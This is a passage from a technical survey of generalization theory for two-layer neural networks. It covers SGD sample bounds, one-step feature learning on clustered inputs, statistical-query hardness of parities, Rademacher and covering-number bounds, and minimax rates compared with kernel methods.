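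Fixed features can learn any target given unlimited data and neurons. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) proves that learning with random ReLU features is universally consistent, meaning that its risk converges to the lowest possible risk for every data distribution. Consistency does not limit the number of examples needed, and the lower bounds above make that number exponential in $d$ for a steep neuron in high dimensions.

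## Whether gradient descent finds a bounded-norm solution

The a priori theorem applies to any training procedure whose final penalised loss is no higher than that of the sampled network, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent meets this condition. For fixed features, this is easy to settle because fitting the output weights is a convex problem. Training both layers is a non-convex problem, and most proofs about it work by identifying a stage of training, or a region of weights, in which the problem is nearly convex.

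### Competing with a certificate

One common strategy is the two-stage training mentioned in the opening section. A gradient step first turns the neurons towards useful directions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, then trains the output weights while the neurons stay frozen. The analysis of this second stage compares SGD's solution with the certificate's output weights $a^*$.

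Let $L(a)$ be the population loss as a function of the output weights, and let SGD start from $a_0=0$ and take steps $a_{t+1}=a_t-\eta g_t$ on fresh batches, so that $g_t$ equals the true gradient on average. The squared distance to the competitor changes by

$$\|a_{t+1}-a^*\|^2-\|a_t-a^*\|^2=-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(a_t-a^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Because $L$ is convex, the average of $g_t\cdot(a_t-a^*)$ is at least $L(a_t)-L(a^*)$. Each step therefore moves the weights closer to $a^*$ on average, as long as their loss is clearly higher than the competitor's. Suppose $\|a^*\|_2\le r$ and $\|g_t\|_2\le G$. Adding up $T$ steps and choosing $\eta=r/(G\sqrt T)$ gives

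$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E\,L(a_t)\;\le\;L(a^*)+\frac{r^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}\;=\;L(a^*)+\frac{rG}{\sqrt T} .$$

Gradient descent comes within $\epsilon$ of the competitor's loss in $(rG/\epsilon)^2$ steps, so doubling the competitor's norm $r$ quadruples the number of steps. Each step uses new examples, so this is also a sample count, and the proof doesn't need Rademacher complexity.

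The smallest-norm representation of the three-bit parity has four neurons, and its output weights have Euclidean length $\sqrt5$. The vector of the four neurons' outputs has length at most $\sqrt{20}$. For the hinge loss, whose slope is at most 1, this gives $rG=10$, and 10,000 examples bring the average loss down to 0.1. If the first layer contains the four neurons for each of the 161,700 triples of input bits, $G^2$ is 161,700 times as large and the number of examples needed rises to 1.6 billion. Most of the reduction in examples therefore comes from having the right neurons in place before the second stage starts.

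The same calculation bounds the norm of the solution. If the competitor fits perfectly and the loss is never negative, the expected squared distance from $a_T$ to $a^*$ is at most $2r^2$, so the root mean square length of $a_T$ is at most about $2.4\,r$. Gradient descent in this stage therefore finds a solution whose norm is comparable to $r$, even without a norm penalty.

Proofs without a competitor have to assume that every step increases the norm of the weights as much as possible. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound the trained weights this way, with a weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ and a constant step size $\eta$. If only the first layer is trained, their bound on its norm levels off at the norm of the output weights divided by $\lambda$. If both layers are trained, the bound on the product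 of their norms grows by a factor of $(1+(1-\lambda)\eta)^2$ at each step. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, a thousand steps multiply the bound by about 60 million.

### One gradient step on clustered inputs

Cornacchia and Massoulié carry out the two-stage argument for inputs with many redundant coordinates. The label is a function $f(s)$ of $N$ hidden random bits $s_1,\dots,s_N$, each $-1$ or 1. The $d$ input coordinates fall into $N$ clusters, and each coordinate in cluster $i$ is $x_j=s_i\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is independent noise with mean $\mu_j$. The signal power of cluster $i$, written $v_i$, is the sum of $\mu_j^2$ over its coordinates.

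In the simplest case, each coordinate equals its hidden bit, except that its sign is flipped with probability $p$, so $\mu_j=1-2p$. With $p=0.2$ and 100 coordinates in the cluster, $v_i=36$. The weighted sum $\sum_j\mu_jx_j$ over the cluster then has mean $36\,s_i$ and standard deviation 4.8, so it almost always has the same sign as the hidden bit. A neuron can therefore recover the bit if its weights within the cluster are proportional to the $\mu_j$, and a single gradient step produces such weights.

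At the start, the biases are zero, the output weights all have the same tiny value, and the input weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The network's own predictions are negligible, so the step on a neuron's input weights is proportional to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$. For coordinate $j$ in cluster $i$, this average is $\mu_j\alpha_i$ plus a small error, with

$$\alpha_i=\mathbb E_s\Big[f(s)\,s_i\,\psi\Big(\sum_k s_kZ_k\Big)\Big],\qquad Z_k=\sum_{j\in\text{cluster }k}\mu_jw_j .$$

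Here $\psi(t)$ is the average of $\sigma'(t+g)$ over Gaussian noise $g$, which stands in for the noise in the coordinates. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the same across the cluster, so the new weights align with the $\mu_j$. After the step, the neuron's input is roughly the scalar $u(s)=c\sum_i\alpha_iv_is_i$, where $s$ denotes the hidden bits and the step size sets the constant $c$.

For the parity of three hidden bits, $\alpha_1$ is the average of $s_2s_3\,\psi(s_1Z_1+s_2Z_2+s_3Z_3)$. Expanding $\psi$ around zero gives $\alpha_1\approx\psi''(0)\,Z_2Z_3$ to leading order. Each $Z_k$ is Gaussian with variance $v_k/d$, so if every cluster has signal power proportional to $d$, the $\alpha_i$ stay the same size as $d$ grows. If the label were the parity of three individual input bits, the $Z_k$ would be single weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$, and $\alpha_1$ would be of order $1/d$, which takes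 about $d^2$ examples to detect.

The theorem's assumptions all concern $u(s)$:

- Every cluster must hold at least a constant fraction of the total signal power. Otherwise $u(s)$ hardly changes when that cluster's bit flips.
- The total signal power must be at least a constant times $d$, which keeps the $Z_k$ from vanishing.
- The initial weights must be random. The differences between values of $u$ are polynomials in the $Z_k$, and a nonzero polynomial of Gaussian variables is rarely close to zero. With high probability, states with different labels therefore receive clearly different values of $u$.
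- The activation must be a polynomial of degree at least $2^N$ whose smoothed derivatives, such as $\psi''(0)$, do not vanish. The high degree makes the linear system for the output weights solvable, since there are up to $2^N$ values of $u$ to fit.

The certificate from the opening section has output weights whose absolute values sum to order $M/\Delta^P$, where $M$ is the largest label, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between values of $u$, and $P$ is the degree of the activation. It fits the labels exactly when the neurons receive $u(s)$, but on real inputs they receive $u(s)$ plus noise of roughly constant size. A polynomial of degree $P$ has slope of order $\Delta^{P-1}$ at inputs of order $\Delta$, so the noise changes the network's output by about $M/\Delta$. This error vanishes as $d$ increases because $\Delta$ grows with the signal power of the clusters.

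### The sample count

The first step must estimate the gradient well in all $d$ coordinates at once. The chance of a large error in any one coordinate falls exponentially with the batch size, so a batch that grows with a power of $\ln d$ is enough. The second stage follows the SGD bound above. The signal power cancels in the product $rG$, because stronger signals make the neurons' outputs larger and the competitor's weights smaller. For an average absolute error of $\epsilon$ and a fixed failure probability, the total number of examples is of order

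$$\underbrace{N\,\ln^2(d)\,\frac{d}{\sum_i v_i}}_{\text{batch size}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{4^N}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{steps}} .$$

Since the signal power is proportional to $d$, the fraction is constant and the count depends on $d$ only through $\ln^2 d$. Going from a thousand coordinates to a million multiplies the count by 4. The count grows much faster with the number of hidden bits, $N$. Going from 3 bits to 10 multiplies $4^N$ by about 16,000 and raises the required degree of the activation from 8 to 1,024. Cornacchia and Massoulié treat $N$ as fixed and suggest that deeper networks might reduce the dependence on $N$.

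They also prove a version for ReLU neurons and clusters of equal size, which holds for a much weaker signal. Because all the initial weights are equal in this version, the theorem has to assume that the first step separates states with different labels. This assumption fails for the parity of three hidden bits, because the step for the first cluster depends on the average of $s_2s_3$ over the four states in which most bits are positive, which is zero.

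### How this differs from ordinary training

The algorithm in the main theorem updates the first layer only once, whereas ordinary training updates all layers together for many steps. It keeps the biases at zero during that update, then redraws them at random from an interval comparable in size to the gap $\Delta$, which a learner would not know. The output weights start so small that the network's predictions do not affect the first step. The algorithm uses new data for every batch, whereas most practical training passes over the same data repeatedly. It also uses polynomial activations of degree 8 or more, which few practitioners use.

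Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers of a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons together to learn the parity of three hidden bits, using batches of 64 fresh examples. With 20% of the copies flipped, the number of examples needed to bring the test loss below 0.05 hardly changed with $d$ once $d$ was large, but it rose as the flip probability approached one half. They also trained a network of 128 neurons to classify cells into three types by their gene activity. The curves of test accuracy against sample size nearly coincided for all inputs of 200 genes or more. Both results agree with the predicted sample count, but joint training may not find its solution in the way the proof describes. The cell types are well separated, which makes that task much easier than learning a parity.

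### Reference networks near the starting weights

Other proofs train all the hidden layers together but keep the weights close to their random starting values, where the network is almost linear in them. The competitor is then a whole network near the starting point, called a *reference network*. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use one for networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $m$, trained with the logistic loss. If $W_t$ denotes all the hidden weights after $t$ steps and $\overline W$ those of the reference network, a sufficiently wide network satisfies

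$$\|W_{t+1}-\overline W\|^2\;\le\;\|W_t-\overline W\|^2-\eta\,\widehat L(W_t)+3\eta\,\widehat L(\overline W).$$

This is the distance argument from the convex case, with slightly worse constants because the network is only approximately linear. Adding up the steps bounds the average training loss by

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\widehat L(W_t)\;\le\;3\,\widehat L(\overline W)+\frac{\|W_0-\overline W\|^2}{\eta T},$$

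and the weights never leave a ball around $\overline W$. A reference network with low loss at a short distance from the start is therefore all that the proof has to supply.

Li and colleagues use a margin assumption to construct a low-loss solution at a bounded distance from initialisation. They assume that moving the weights along some unit-length direction $W_*$ shifts the output on every training example towards its label at a rate of at least $\gamma$. Since the network initially outputs zero, moving a distance of $2\ln(T)/\gamma$ along $W_*$ gives every example a margin of about $2\ln T$ and a logistic loss below $1/T$. For $\gamma=0.1$, a step size of 0.1 and $T=10^7$ steps, the distance is 322 and the bound on the average training loss is 0.10.

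$1/\gamma$ replaces the certificate's norm. It is the length of the weight change that gives every example a margin of 1 in the linear approximation. This length is the kernel norm for the initial network's tangent kernel, so the limits of fixed features also apply to this kind of training.

To pass from training loss to population loss, Li and colleagues use a complexity bound that tightens as the training loss approaches zero. Averaged over the steps, the population loss is of order

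$$\frac{L^6}{n\,\gamma^2}$$

up to logarithms. Earlier results for deep ReLU networks fell only as $1/\sqrt n$, while a $1/n$ bound for deep networks with smooth activations grew exponentially with the depth. The width requirement is still enormous. Bounding the training loss alone takes a width of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, which is about $4\times10^{15}$ for three layers and $\gamma=0.1$, and the bound on the population loss multiplies this by $n^3d$.

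They tested the prediction on Wei and colleagues' task with two informative coordinates, described in the previous section. There $1/\gamma$ is of order $d$, so the predicted rate is $d^2/n$. In small experiments that started from 6 dimensions and 64 examples, two-layer networks with only 128 neurons had test errors of about $0.15\,d^2/n$. The rate also agrees with the lower bound of order $d^2$ examples that Wei and colleagues proved for tangent-kernel predictors.

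For regression with smooth activations, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compare the network with a moving competitor instead. They run gradient descent on the network and, in the proof, on the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network with the same data and step size. After $T$ steps, the mean squared difference between the two predictors is at most of order $C^L d\,(\eta T)^4/m$, where $C$ depends on the activation. Known results for the kernel method then carry over to a wide enough network. The excess risk is of order

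$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+q)}$$

up to logarithms, provided $2\beta+q>1$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, with $\beta\ge\frac12$ guaranteeing a finite kernel norm, and $q$ between 0 and 1 measures the size of the kernel's function space. No estimator has a faster worst-case rate under these conditions.

For $\beta=\frac12$ and $q=1$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, which gradient descent reaches in about $\sqrt n$ steps. The theorem requires a width of $C^Ld\,n^{5/2}$, or $10^{10}\,C^Ld$ neurons per layer for 10,000 examples. The corresponding result for SGD requires a width of order $n^3$. The rate is optimal for targets well matched to the kernel, but a target with infinite kernel norm may have a very small $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues leave open the case in which the neurons change substantially during training.

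### Why existence is not enough

These theorems assume data on which the first gradients carry a strong signal. Without such an assumption, a certificate may exist even though no known efficient algorithm finds a network to match it. Minimising the loss over functions of bounded variation norm is a convex problem, but Bach's algorithm for it has to solve an NP-hard problem to find each new neuron. For threshold units, this means finding the half-space that best separates the training points with positive errors from those with negative errors. Bach also tried replacing this search with a larger convex problem solvable in polynomial time, but the guarantees then required a number of examples exponential in $d$. He left open whether any polynomial-time method could avoid that.

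NP-hardness concerns the worst data sets, but parities of random bits are strong evidence that the problem can also be hard on random inputs. The explicit representation from the section on finding certificates gives a parity of $k$ bits a norm of at most about $3k^2$, so even the parity of a chosen half of the input bits needs only polynomially many examples.

Without noise, Gaussian elimination learns a parity function quickly. If we write the bits and labels as 0 and 1, the label is the sum of the relevant bits modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation for the unknown set of bits. With 100 input bits, 110 random examples determine the set with probability above 99.9%, and solving the equations takes about a million elementary operations. We can then write down a small-norm network that computes the function, so an algorithm other than gradient descent can efficiently produce a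 bounded-norm solution here.

This algorithm fails when the labels are noisy. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, a set of 100 examples contains no errors about once in 38,000 attempts, and a set of 1,000 examples about once in $6\times10^{45}$. The noisy problem is called *learning parity with noise*. No one has found an efficient algorithm for it in decades of research, and some cryptographic schemes depend on its being hard.

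With label noise, the conditional mean of the label is the parity multiplied by 0.8. Its norm is therefore 20% smaller, and the a priori theorem still gives a polynomial sample size. A polynomial-time algorithm that minimised the penalised loss on every data set would therefore learn noisy parities in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists if learning noisy parities is as hard as cryptographers assume.

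### What gradients reveal about a parity

Gaussian elimination combines the exact labels of individual examples, whereas gradient methods mostly use averages over examples. The *statistical-query* model describes algorithms that use only averages. Such an algorithm chooses a bounded function of an example and its label, and receives its expected value with an error of at most $\tau$. A gradient estimated from $n$ examples is roughly such an answer, with $\tau\approx1/\sqrt n$.

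Since the parities of uniformly random bits are orthonormal, any function $h$ with mean square at most 1 satisfies

$$\sum_S\big(\mathbb E\,h(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big)^2\le1,$$

where $\chi_S$ is the parity of the bits in $S$. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation above $\tau$ with $h$. For all the others, zero is a valid answer, and the query then rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ parities of ten bits out of 100. With $\tau=0.001$, as for a million examples, identifying the right one can take 17 million queries. If the parity may involve any number of the 100 bits, it can take about $10^{24}$, although its norm is below 30,000.

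A gradient step on one neuron uses $d$ such averages, one for each input weight. Because $x_j^2=1$, multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_j$ removes $j$ from the set $S$ if it is there and adds it otherwise. The gradient for input $j$ therefore measures how strongly $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ correlates with a parity of $k-1$ bits if $j$ is relevant, or $k+1$ bits if it isn't. For a suitably biased neuron with equal weights on all inputs, the first correlation is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ and the second is smaller by a factor of about $d$. One neuron is enough to identify all $k$ bits, but only if the averages are accurate to about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. For $k=3$ and $d=100$ that is 10,000, ignoring constants. Clustered inputs strengthen this weak signal in the model of Cornacchia and Massoulié.

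### Representing a parity and discovering it

More neurons can compensate for less accurate gradient averages. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, quantify this trade-off in an idealised model of training. Their learner receives the gradient of each input weight with an error of at most $\tau$, which an adversary may choose, and leaves the first layer unchanged when all the gradients it receives are zero.

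A learner can instead use many neurons, each connected to a pool of $s$ inputs. A smaller pool gives a stronger signal, of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, but more pools are then needed so that, for each of the $k$ relevant bits, some pool contains the other $k-1$. About $(d/s)^{k-1}\ln d$ pools are enough. With $k=3$ relevant bits out of $d=100$ and pools of $s=10$, that is roughly 460 neurons, and measuring the signal to an accuracy of about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 examples, compared with 10,000 for the single neuron above.

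Their lower bound depends on the variety of neurons, because duplicate neurons add no information. The *effective width* $R$ of a layer is the smallest dimension of a linear space that comes within a small distance of every neuron, measured in variation norm. The gradient averages then lie close to a linear space of dimension at most about $d^2R$. By the counting argument of Kamath and colleagues, if this dimension is small compared with $\tau^2$ times the number of parities, some parity has no correlation larger than $\tau$ with any available average. For that parity, all the answers can be zero, so the first layer never changes.

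For a fixed $k$, this argument shows that the effective width must be at least of order $d^{k-2}\tau^2$. Changing the signs of a neuron's weights does not change the size of its response to a parity. Singh and colleagues therefore count neurons that differ only in these signs as one, which improves the bound to $d^{k-1}\tau^2$. The pools match this bound up to logarithms. Once the relevant bits are known, the parity can be represented with a number of neurons proportional to $k$, whatever $d$ is, but discovering a three-bit parity at a fixed accuracy takes an effective width of order $d^2$.

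Setting $\tau^2=1/n$ turns this into the approximate rule

$$n\,R\;\approx\;d^{k-1}.$$

The rule assumes that the learner can average over $n$ examples before its neurons change much, which SGD does only roughly. Singh and colleagues also leave open whether SGD can extract more from single examples than the statistical-query model allows. In their experiments on three-bit parities, the number of input bits $d$ ranged from 5 to 11. The estimated effective width, summed over all steps until the network succeeded, grew approximately as $d^2$. This range of $d$ is small, and the estimate is only an upper bound on the true effective width.

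### Fitting the sample too early

Before the first layer has learned which bits are relevant, the output layer can start to fit the training labels using the initial neurons. Singh and colleagues show that this can require very large weights.

Suppose the initial neurons lie within a distance $\rho$ of an $R$-dimensional space that does not depend on the target. On $n$ training examples, with $n$ well below the square root of the number of possible parities, the labels of a random parity behave like a vector with no preferred direction. The $R$-dimensional space then accounts for a fraction of only about $R/n$ of the vector's squared length. The rest has to come from the small parts of the neurons that lie outside the space, each of size at most $\rho$ for tanh neurons. With $\mu=1-R/n$, ignoring a small correction, an exact fit on the initial neurons requires

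$$\sum_p|a_p|\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\sqrt{\frac\mu2}$$

for at least a fraction $\mu/(2-\mu)$ of all parities. If $R$ is a tenth of $n$ and $\rho=0.01$, at least 82% of parities require output weights that add up to 67 or more.

Such a fit has no useful norm-based guarantee. For frozen neurons with total output weight $A$, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order $A\big(\sqrt{R/n}+\rho\big)$, and here $A\rho$ alone is at least 0.67. A network with the right neurons could represent the function with a small norm, but with its initial neurons it can match the labels only by magnifying tiny differences between them.

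The large weights also help, because they make early fitting difficult and so give the first layer more time to find the relevant bits. This benefit can disappear once $R$ is comparable to $n$, since the initial neurons may then fit the labels without unusually large weights. In experiments on three bits out of ten, networks with a larger effective width fitted the training data in fewer steps, but beyond a certain width they took longer to reach high test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest that when the output layer fits the data quickly, it removes the errors that would otherwise drive changes in the first layer. The runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the predicted trade-off between width and time, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

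## How tight the bounds are

A norm-based guarantee can be loose in three ways. The estimate of the norm ball's Rademacher complexity may be too large. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate derived from it may be slower than the best rate any learner can achieve over the ball. Finally, the target may be much easier to learn than the hardest targets in the ball. In high dimensions, the first two loosen the bound by little more than constant and logarithmic factors, but the third can make the error fall at a faster rate than the bound.

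### A lower bound from linear functions

The section on finite-sample guarantees showed that $\mathcal F_Q$, the set of two-layer ReLU networks with path norm at most $Q$, has complexity at most $2Q\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. A lower bound only requires a simpler set of functions inside the ball. Since $\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)=t$,

$$\frac Q2\,\sigma(v\cdot x)-\frac Q2\,\sigma(-v\cdot x)=\frac Q2\,v\cdot x .$$

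For $\|v\|_1=1$ this network has path norm $Q$, so the ball contains every linear function whose weights have $\ell_1$ norm at most $Q/2$. Therefore

$$\widehat R_n(\mathcal F_Q)\;\ge\;\frac{Q}{2n}\;\mathbb E\max_{j\le d}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i x_{ij}\Big| .$$

One input coordinate always equals 1. If we keep only that coordinate, the maximum becomes the absolute value of a sum of $n$ random signs, whose mean is at least $\sqrt{n/2}$. This gives

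$$\widehat R_n(\mathcal F_Q)\;\ge\;\frac{Q}{2\sqrt2\,\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.35\,Q}{\sqrt n}.$$

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) use this construction to prove the bound in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*. For smooth activations that vanish at zero, they obtain a lower bound of order only $Q/n$. A neuron with such an activation is nearly linear only for small inputs, so the input weights in the construction have to shrink as $n$ grows.

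For $d=100$ the upper bound is $6.5\,Q/\sqrt n$, about 18 times the lower bound. Most of this gap arises because the lower bound leaves out the other coordinates. If they are independent random bits, the expected maximum over 100 coordinates is about $2.75\sqrt n$, which raises the lower bound to $1.4\,Q/\sqrt n$ and reduces the gap to a factor of less than 5. The logarithm is therefore necessary for such data, even at ordinary sizes. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) show in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* that no bound for $\ell_1$-limited linear functions can avoid it, though their example has $2^n$ coordinates for $n$ examples, which they call unrealistic.

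These bounds apply to the complexity of the predictors, but a generalisation guarantee needs the complexity of their losses. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the two can differ when the loss is bounded, because the complexity of the predictors grows with the range of their outputs. In one dimension, the functions $wx$ with $|w|\le Q/2$ have complexity of order $Q/\sqrt n$, but clipping their outputs to $[-1,1]$ makes the complexity of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every $Q$. Clipping helps much less in high dimensions. With $d=100$ and $Q=10$, the ball contains linear functions with 25 nonzero weights of size 0.2. Their outputs on random bits have a root mean square of 1, so clipping changes them only moderately.

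A lower bound based on linear functions can underestimate the complexity of a norm-bounded class. For networks with limits on the spectral norms of their weight matrices, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) finds that such a bound lacks several terms of the upper bound. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a stronger lower bound for a related class, which exceeds the best bound obtainable from linear networks by a factor of order $\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the width.

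### Why the squared loss allows a faster rate

No refinement of the complexity estimate can improve on $n^{-1/2}$. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) observes that even a class containing only the constants $-1$ and 1 has complexity of this order. A faster rate requires an argument that does not treat all functions in the ball alike.

Let $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$ with independent noise of variance $s^2$, and let $\hat f$ minimise the squared training error over all functions of norm at most $V$, including $f^*$. Since $\hat f$ fits the labels at least as well as $f^*$ does, expanding the squares gives

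$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2\;\le\;\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

The right side contains the difference $\hat f-f^*$, so it shrinks as $\hat f$ approaches the target. If we bound it by its largest value over the whole ball, we don't use this fact and get the $n^{-1/2}$ rate again. *Localisation* uses it through the *local complexity* $G_n(\delta)$. This is the expected largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i\xi_ih(x_i)$ over all $h$ that are differences between two functions in the ball and have root mean square at most $\delta$ on the sample. The mean squared error is then roughly the value of $\delta^2$ at which $\delta^2=2G_n(\delta)$. Localisation relies on the squared term on the left.

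### Covering numbers

To estimate $G_n(\delta)$ we need to know how many clearly different functions the ball contains. The *covering number* $N(t)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the ball lies within root-mean-square distance $t$ of one of them. A standard result, Dudley's entropy integral, bounds the local complexity by

$$G_n(\delta)\;\lesssim\;\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\delta\sqrt{\ln N(t)}\,dt .$$

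Suppose $\ln N(t)$ is of order $(V/t)^p$ for some $p<2$. The integral is then of order $V^{p/2}\delta^{1-p/2}$, and solving $\delta^2=2G_n(\delta)$ gives

$$\delta^2\;\approx\;\Big(\frac{s^2V^p}{n}\Big)^{2/(2+p)} .$$

A smaller $p$ means a faster rate. At $p=2$ the exponent of $n$ is $\frac12$, the value the Rademacher bound gives. Liu and colleagues deduce from that bound that $\ln N(t)\le 70\,\ln(d)/t^2$ for $V=1$.

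They then improve the exponent to $p=2d/(d+2)$. The grouped sampling of Klusowski and Barron shows where it comes from. A neuron has about $d$ parameters, so $k$ groups of diameter about $k^{-1/d}$ can cover all neurons, and a sample of about $k$ neurons has an error of order $k^{-1/2-1/d}$. Describing such a sample takes about $k$ numbers, so $\ln N(t)$ is of order $k$ up to logarithms. Setting $t=k^{-1/2-1/d}$ gives $k=t^{-2d/(d+2)}$. The actual proof applies a general theorem on weighted averages, due to van der Vaart and Wellner, which removes the logarithms. Putting this $p$ into the formula for $\delta^2$ gives the rate in Liu and colleagues' theorem,

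$$n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)} .$$

The exponent is 0.58 for $d=5$ and 0.505 for $d=100$. With a million examples, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.505 lowers the rate by only 7%.

The constants outweigh this gain. For $d\ge5$, Liu and colleagues prove that $\ln N(t)\le10^7\,d\,t^{-2d/(d+2)}$. This bound is smaller than the one with $p=2$ only for $t$ below about $10^{-10}$ at $d=5$, and below about $10^{-165}$ at $d=100$. With this constant and $V=s=1$, the formula for $\delta^2$ gives a value below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $10^7d$, which is a billion examples for $d=100$. A more careful proof would probably give a much smaller constant. The advantage of Liu and colleagues' bound is that it depends on $d$ explicitly and only linearly.

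### The best possible exponent

The exponent $2d/(d+2)$ can be improved. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, prove that the exact exponent for mean squared distance on a bounded region is $p=2d/(d+3)$. Their upper bound relies on a neuron's output varying smoothly with its weights. Polynomial interpolation can therefore predict most of the difference between neurons within each group, leaving sampling to handle only the rest. This lowers the sampling error to $k^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$. For the lower bound, they find a large collection of nearly orthogonal functions in the ball. They warn that the constants may be large, and Liu and colleagues object that these could grow exponentially with $d$.

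With this $p$, the formula for $\delta^2$ becomes

$$V^{2d/(2d+3)}\Big(\frac{s^2}{n}\Big)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)} .$$

In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) prove this bound up to logarithmic factors for Gaussian noise. Their estimator minimises the squared error under a limit on the norm, which ignores the linear part of the function. A sufficiently wide network trained with weight decay to a global minimum gives the same solutions if the weight-decay coefficient matches the limit.

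They also prove that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate, so this is the *minimax rate*. Counting information shows why the upper and lower bounds agree. Suppose the ball contains $M$ functions at distances of about $\delta$ from each other, and one of them is the target. With Gaussian noise, $n$ examples provide information of order $n\delta^2/s^2$ about the target, and identifying it requires $\ln M$. If $\ln M$ is much larger than $n\delta^2/s^2$, every learner must often choose the wrong function, which gives a squared error of order $\delta^2$. Since $\ln M$ can be of order $(V/\delta)^p$, the two quantities balance when $n\delta^2/s^2=(V/\delta)^p$. Solving for $\delta^2$ gives the same expression as before.

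An argument of this kind also gives the lower bound for Ma and Yang's rate $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$ for functions of bounded spectral Barron norm. Here $s$ is now the power of the frequency in the norm, and $p=2d/(d+2s)$. At $d=100$, raising $s$ from 2 to 50 improves the exponent from 0.51 to 0.67, but bounding the norm then becomes extremely restrictive. For example, the wave $\cos(2\pi x_1)$ has norm $2^s$ on the whole space, which is 4 for $s=2$ and about $10^{15}$ for $s=50$.

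Kernel methods do much worse over the variation ball. Parhi and Nowak consider all *linear* methods, whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, as those of kernel ridge regression do. They prove that the worst-case error of any such method is at least of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ for uniformly distributed inputs. This exponent is also exact. Siegel and Xu show that some $m$-dimensional space of functions approximates the whole ball with mean squared error of order $m^{-3/d}$, and estimating $m$ coefficients adds an error of order $m/n$. At $m=n^{d/(d+3)}$ both errors are of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, which matches the lower bound. The kernel lower bound of order $n^{-1/d}$ that Liu and colleagues cite is therefore too pessimistic for uniform inputs and squared error. For $d=100$, halving the error takes about 22 billion times as many examples, rather than the $2^{100}$ times as many that a rate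 of $n^{-1/d}$ would require.

| Targets and method | Exponent of $n$ | $d=5$ | $d=100$ | Increase in $n$ for a tenfold lower error, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ball, Rademacher bound | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.500 | 100 times |
| Variation ball, Liu and colleagues | $(d+2)/(2d+2)$ | 0.58 | 0.505 | 96 times |
| Variation ball, best possible | $(d+3)/(2d+3)$ | 0.62 | 0.507 | 94 times |
| Variation ball, best linear method | $3/(d+3)$ | 0.38 | 0.029 | $2\times10^{34}$ times |
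| Spectral ball, $s=2$, best possible | $(d+4)/(2d+4)$ | 0.64 | 0.510 | 92 times |
| Spectral ball, $s=50$, best possible | $(d+100)/(2d+100)$ | 0.95 | 0.667 | 32 times |

In low dimensions, linear methods are nearly as good. For $d=1$ the exponents are 0.80 for networks and 0.75 for linear methods. Parhi and Nowak illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly in some regions and slowly in others. A cubic smoothing spline, which is a kernel method, has one smoothing parameter for the whole line. It either flattened the fast oscillations or followed the noise in the slow regions. A fit of small variation norm adapted to both. They tuned the smoothing by hand, so the example is only qualitative.

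Liu and colleagues tested the rates with a single ReLU neuron in three dimensions, solving a convex reformulation of the training problem to obtain exact global minima. From 10 to 1,000 examples, the error fell at the same rate for their path-norm method and for the tangent kernel. The test could hardly have shown a difference, because the test set had only 20 points and the worst-case exponents for $d=3$, 0.67 and 0.50, would separate the two errors by a factor of only about two over this range. On medical data with 30 features, the path-norm method had a much lower error than the kernel.

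### Why a particular target can be easier

In the one-neuron experiment described earlier, the network's error fell with exponents between 1.0 and 1.2, about twice the best worst-case exponent in high dimensions. This is consistent with the minimax rate, which depends on the hardest target in the ball at each sample size, and that target changes as the sample grows.

Averages of three-bit parities show this clearly. Let the inputs be 100 random bits, let the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let the target be the average of $k$ different three-bit parities. Each parity has norm 16, so the average has norm at most 16 for every $k$. The parities are orthonormal, so the target's mean square is $1/k$, and $n$ examples carry at most $n/(2k)$ units of information about which $k$ parities it contains. Identifying them takes the logarithm of the number of possible choices:

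- For $k=1$ there are 161,700 choices, with logarithm 12, so at least 24 examples are necessary.
- For $k=100$ the logarithm is 836, so at least about 167,000 examples are necessary.

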